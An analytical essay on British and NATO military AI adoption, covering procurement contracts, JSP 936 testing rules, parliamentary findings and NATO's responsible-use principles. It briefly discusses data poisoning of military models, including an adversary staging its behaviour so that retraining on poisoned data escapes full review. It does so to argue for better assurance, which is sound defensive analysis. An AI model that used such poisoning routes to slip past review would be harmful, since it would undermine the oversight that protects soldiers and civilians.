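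Suppose a ministry buys software to recognise enemy vehicles in drone footage, and the supplier demonstrates it on the supplier's own pictures. If the ministry has no test pictures of its own and no right to inspect the training data, it cannot tell whether that data was sound and would probably miss data poisoning. After delivery, the enemy will repaint or replace its vehicles, and the model will become less accurate. If the contract treats the software as a finished product, nobody will be responsible for noticing the decline.

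Culture affects how people handle doubts about an AI system. An officer whose promotion depends on getting a project to the front line has a reason to play down a bad test result. If a force punishes every failed experiment, officers will avoid experiments, and soldiers may first use AI in a crisis, with no experience of when it goes wrong. Ignorance about AI makes both problems worse, because people don't ask about weaknesses they haven't heard of. These are plausible ways an accident could happen, not documented cases.

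### Suppliers and hype

Much of the best public evidence on suppliers comes from the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). James Black of RAND Europe told the inquiry that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has leverage over the big arms companies because it is their main customer. A software firm with many civilian clients needs the MOD less, so it can presumably refuse requests to see its training data more easily.

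AI also ties armed forces and their suppliers together for longer. A company that sells a vehicle is largely done once it hands over the keys, Black explained, whereas software needs constant feedback and updates. If the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws the product, the force may be left with a model it cannot retrain or repair.

Ertan also asked her interviewees about hype. The defence communities she studied were increasingly interested in the security implications of AI as well as in AI itself, and she does not portray them as gullible. But hype can distort purchases even if nobody is fooled. Keith Dear, who submitted evidence to the committee, wrote that British leaders often praised AI in speeches without specifying what they wanted, how or by when. Companies responded with "PowerPoint deep" sales pitches while they waited for funded contracts with clear specifications. A ministry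 in that position ends up comparing presentations, from which it can learn very little about how the products would behave in the field.

### Britain's starting point in 2021

The UK takes military AI more seriously than most of its allies. One witness told the committee that the UK invests an estimated twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. So if the MOD isn't ready, many smaller defence ministries probably aren't either.

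The UK had no military AI strategy in 2021, according to Gray and Ertan's country profile. In November 2020 the government had announced a new AI agency alongside a £16.5 billion increase in defence funding, but it had published few details about the agency's role. Gray and Ertan quote an analyst's list of seven existing bodies whose work the agency might draw on or coordinate, including a government AI laboratory, an Army division and an Air Force office for rapid purchases. The list suggests that responsibility was already scattered, though Gray and Ertan do not criticise the arrangement.

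Gray and Ertan's equipment list shows how much the forces relied on outside companies. It includes drones from Thales, Boeing and AeroVironment, uncrewed vessels from L3Harris, underwater vehicles from Kongsberg, and a data analysis project that Deloitte ran for Army headquarters. They name the companies but don't examine the contracts, so the list doesn't show how badly the MOD had protected itself.

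### The 2022 strategy and the 2024 rules

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) filled the most obvious gap by publishing its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The strategy set out to make defence "AI ready", adopt AI quickly and widely, strengthen the British AI industry, and influence how other countries develop the technology. It gave each part of defence five questions for judging its own readiness, covering where AI would help, culture and skills, data, computing power, and whether the organisation can build, test and update models quickly enough. These questions overlap heavily with Ertan's list, so by 2022 the MOD had recognised most of the organisational problems she named.

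The strategy was much less specific about fixing these problems. It states that no one has overall responsibility for AI in defence. It told each part of defence to respond within six months, but two and a half years later the House of Commons Defence Committee could not establish which parts had done so, and only the Army had published its own full strategy. The MOD also missed one of the strategy's few dated commitments, which was to provide a cloud computing service for secret data by the end of 2022.

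In November 2024 the MOD issued JSP 936, a defence-wide directive on dependable AI. Di Cooke describes its requirements in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Staff must rate each system's risk on a five-level scale and define the conditions in which it should work. They must then test it within those conditions, at their limits and on inputs it was not designed for. This testing directly addresses brittleness, because a system cannot pass by working only in ordinary conditions.

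JSP 936 also requires staff to monitor performance after delivery and to continue assurance (gathering evidence that a system is safe) whenever somebody modifies the model. It says contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and the resulting models. This wording is weak because an official who considers access and then gives it up for a lower price has arguably complied. The instruction to monitor "at an appropriate rate" is also weak because it does not specify what to write in a contract.

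The Defence Committee complained instead that JSP 936 contained detailed guidance on managing risk but little mention of pace. It wanted to see more of the cultural shift towards speed that the MOD had promised.

### What Parliament found

In January 2025 the committee concluded that the MOD was, by its own admission, not yet "AI ready". It described a "say-do gap" in which AI was called transformative in speeches but the department treated it as a novelty. Witnesses knew of few systems that had moved from small experiments to regular use.

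RAND Europe's most important finding for Ertan's argument is that technical expertise was concentrated in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Defence AI Centre, while officials in the separate commands of the Army, Navy and Air Force decided what to buy. A ministry with excellent specialists can therefore still sign a contract that none of them has read. The specialists also lacked seniority, since the head of the Defence AI Centre was a one-star officer, the lowest rank of general or its equivalent. About forty senior leaders had taken a digital training programme, but at the time it included only one session on AI.

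Hiring more experts is difficult. Witnesses agreed that public-sector pay was well below the market rate, though the MOD said a new pay framework could add up to £18,000 a year for some staff. Faculty AI, a British company, pointed out that even labelling data for a model can require people with security clearance.

The committee is convincing on these organisational facts, several of which ministers and officials confirmed. Its advice to move faster deserves more caution. Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Faculty AI gave evidence, and they would profit if the MOD bought more AI with fewer obstacles. The committee also chose not to examine whether AI weapons were safe, reliable and accountable, because a House of Lords committee had recently done so. It therefore treated readiness mainly as the ability to adopt AI, while Ertan is at least as concerned with the ability to use it safely.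 A ministry that quickly bought a start-up's model it had no means of examining could satisfy the committee and still worry her.

### Faster buying since 2025

The MOD's 2025 report *Laying the Groundwork* covers the first year in which the ministry's responsible AI senior officers put JSP 936 into practice. Cooke writes that the report divides the skills problem into recruiting outside experts, training some existing staff intensively and teaching everyone else the basics. The report recognises that assurance needs qualified people, but it doesn't set out a separate path for those who buy AI, so it only partly addresses the gap between expertise and purchasing decisions.

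There was also little outside scrutiny that year. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that its Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes outside advisers, met in December for the first time since February. Between those meetings, the government published a Strategic Defence Review and began to reorganise the department.

Purchasing is now meant to be much faster. In April 2026 the MOD opened a three-month route for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf products, according to CSIS. The MOD had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, though the two figures cover different kinds of purchase. A buyer with three months needs test data and trained staff in place before the process begins.

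A commercial team in the MOD has developed a course called "How to buy AI" with the Defence AI Centre. The MOD has also launched the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under adversarial conditions. The imaginary buyer of drone software lacked this kind of testing. But the arena is a pilot that has not been made permanent, and Cooke thinks the training cannot keep up with the volume of purchases ahead.

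The MOD's contracts have changed least. Its standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents and do not properly cover training data or model weights, the numbers a model has learned. Cooke wants new clauses that secure rights to both and require suppliers to disclose any other company's model in their product. Suppliers would also deposit the weights and data with a neutral third party so the MOD could recover them if a company failed or refused access. These measures would make a poisoned model easier to repair. Cooke's brief makes recommendations but gives no example of a British system that failed because its contract lacked such clauses.

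### NATO's uneven members

The differences between allies are larger than those within the MOD. Gray and Ertan list no AI strategy for Albania and no systems in any of their four categories. Bulgaria had a national strategy that did not mention the armed forces, and the only systems Gray and Ertan list there are a small American drone and an American missile. The Pentagon, by contrast, requested $800 million for its joint AI centre and Project Maven in its 2021 budget.

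An ally that has bought little AI has also avoided many of its risks, but the gap between allies becomes a problem when they fight together. Gray and Ertan warn that separate national development will make it harder to share data and AI applications in multinational operations. For example, one country's analysts may label drone footage in a way that another country's software cannot use.

Allies may not mean the same thing by "autonomous". The MOD's definition in the 2021 profile required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Britain's Brimstone missile can select and attack its own target within an assigned area, but it could fall short of that definition. An ally with a lower threshold would call it autonomous, so an agreed limit on autonomous weapons might cover Brimstone under the ally's definition but not under the MOD's.

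Common standards are possible where countries use the same equipment. A British general told the Defence Committee that the UK, the United States and Australia were developing an AI framework for the P-8 patrol aircraft, which all three fly, with shared data and cloud standards that might spread to other allies. But if several countries train their models on the same data, an enemy who poisons it can harm them all.

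In March 2026 the UK government directed departments to prioritise British AI suppliers. This could make the MOD less dependent on foreign companies and less exposed to export bans, but if every ally did the same, NATO would have more national systems to connect.

### Common principles

NATO decides by consensus and cannot compel a member to test its systems properly, but Gray and Ertan think it is a good place to build norms because it brings the allies together and can offer guidance to those that ask. In her thesis, Ertan likewise describes international military organisations as a productive way to develop common approaches. Her chapter with Christie, *NATO and Artificial Intelligence*, treats adoption and responsible use as parts of one policy. Christie also co-wrote the NATO magazine article that Gray and Ertan cite on the alliance's AI strategy, so these are sympathetic accounts by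 people close to the institution.

The strategy, which NATO adopted in October 2021, is the best evidence for their claim. NATO published only a summary, but it includes six principles of responsible use:

- lawfulness, so that allies follow national and international law
- responsibility and accountability, so that people answer for what a system does
- explainability and traceability, so that people can understand and review its results
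- reliability, so that a system has a defined purpose and developers test it for safety and security
- governability, so that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off
- bias mitigation, so that developers reduce unintended bias in data and software

Among NATO's principles, explainability addresses the black-box problem, reliability addresses brittleness, and governability addresses human oversight. The principles also show how a norm can spread without compulsion. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and within two years the whole alliance had agreed to a very similar list.

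NATO's six principles are harder to apply than to agree on. They do not specify how much explanation is enough for a neural network, or how many failures make a system unreliable, and an ally with no testing laboratory cannot check whether a system meets them. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 keeps the principles and takes account of generative AI. It also partly addresses these problems by calling for an alliance-wide testing and evaluation network that includes centres linked to DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator. The network could help smaller allies most, provided that they use it and that suppliers let them submit their models.

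### The danger of moving slowly

A force can also lose lives by adopting AI too late. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the Defence Committee that the enemy may need only a few weeks on the battlefield to learn to defeat a new drone. If approval takes a year, soldiers will receive a drone that no longer works. Simona Soare of Lancaster University added that British defence tries hard to avoid purchases it will regret, but that it also loses capability when excessive caution wastes time.

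This objection is strong for cheap drones but much weaker for software that selects targets or controls air defences. If an experimental drone crashes, one drone is lost, whereas a faulty target list can lead to civilian deaths before anyone notices the error. Black pointed out that Ukraine accepts risks because Russia's invasion threatens its existence. A country at peace has more time for tests. The five risk levels in JSP 936 would in principle let the MOD quickly adopt software that forecasts demand for spare parts and take longer over weapons.

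In 2025 Ertan sat on the opening panel of a workshop in London. The programme from William & Mary (2025) lists her as a cyber and hybrid policy officer at NATO Headquarters. The other panellists came from Palantir, King's College London and the CCDCOE. In their workshop report, Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker record a consensus that innovation is a strategic necessity for NATO and that "risks must be taken" to keep an edge. The panel also thought NATO's procurement was too slow for new technologies.

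That was the panel's consensus as three graduate students summarised it, and they don't attribute the words to Ertan. It doesn't flatly contradict her earlier work, which supported adoption and listed procurement barriers among the problems. How far the two conflict depends largely on what kind of risk the panel meant. Bekkers and colleagues mention "measured risks" in financing innovation, and losing money on a failed prototype doesn't endanger anyone. If the panel also meant putting poorly tested systems into service, the conflict with the 2021 report would be serious.

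Either way, the panel's emphasis differed from Gray and Ertan's. The panel wanted NATO to balance better capabilities against the alliance's cohesion, while Gray and Ertan had weighed the benefits of AI against its security weaknesses. But a brief summary of a panel that included a serving NATO official and a supplier is poor evidence that Ertan has changed her mind.

Better preparation would remove some of the conflict between speed and safety, but not all of it, since a force with its own test data and trained buyers can approve a good system sooner. According to Cooke, the European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that military AI needs updates too often for a full round of approval each time. Cooke therefore proposes a quicker review for routine changes, such as retraining a model on fresh data from the same kind of operation, and a full review for a new design or use. That seems reasonable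 for gradual changes in weather or equipment, but an enemy can influence the fresh data by staging its behaviour. The model might then get only the quicker review just after learning from data meant to deceive it.
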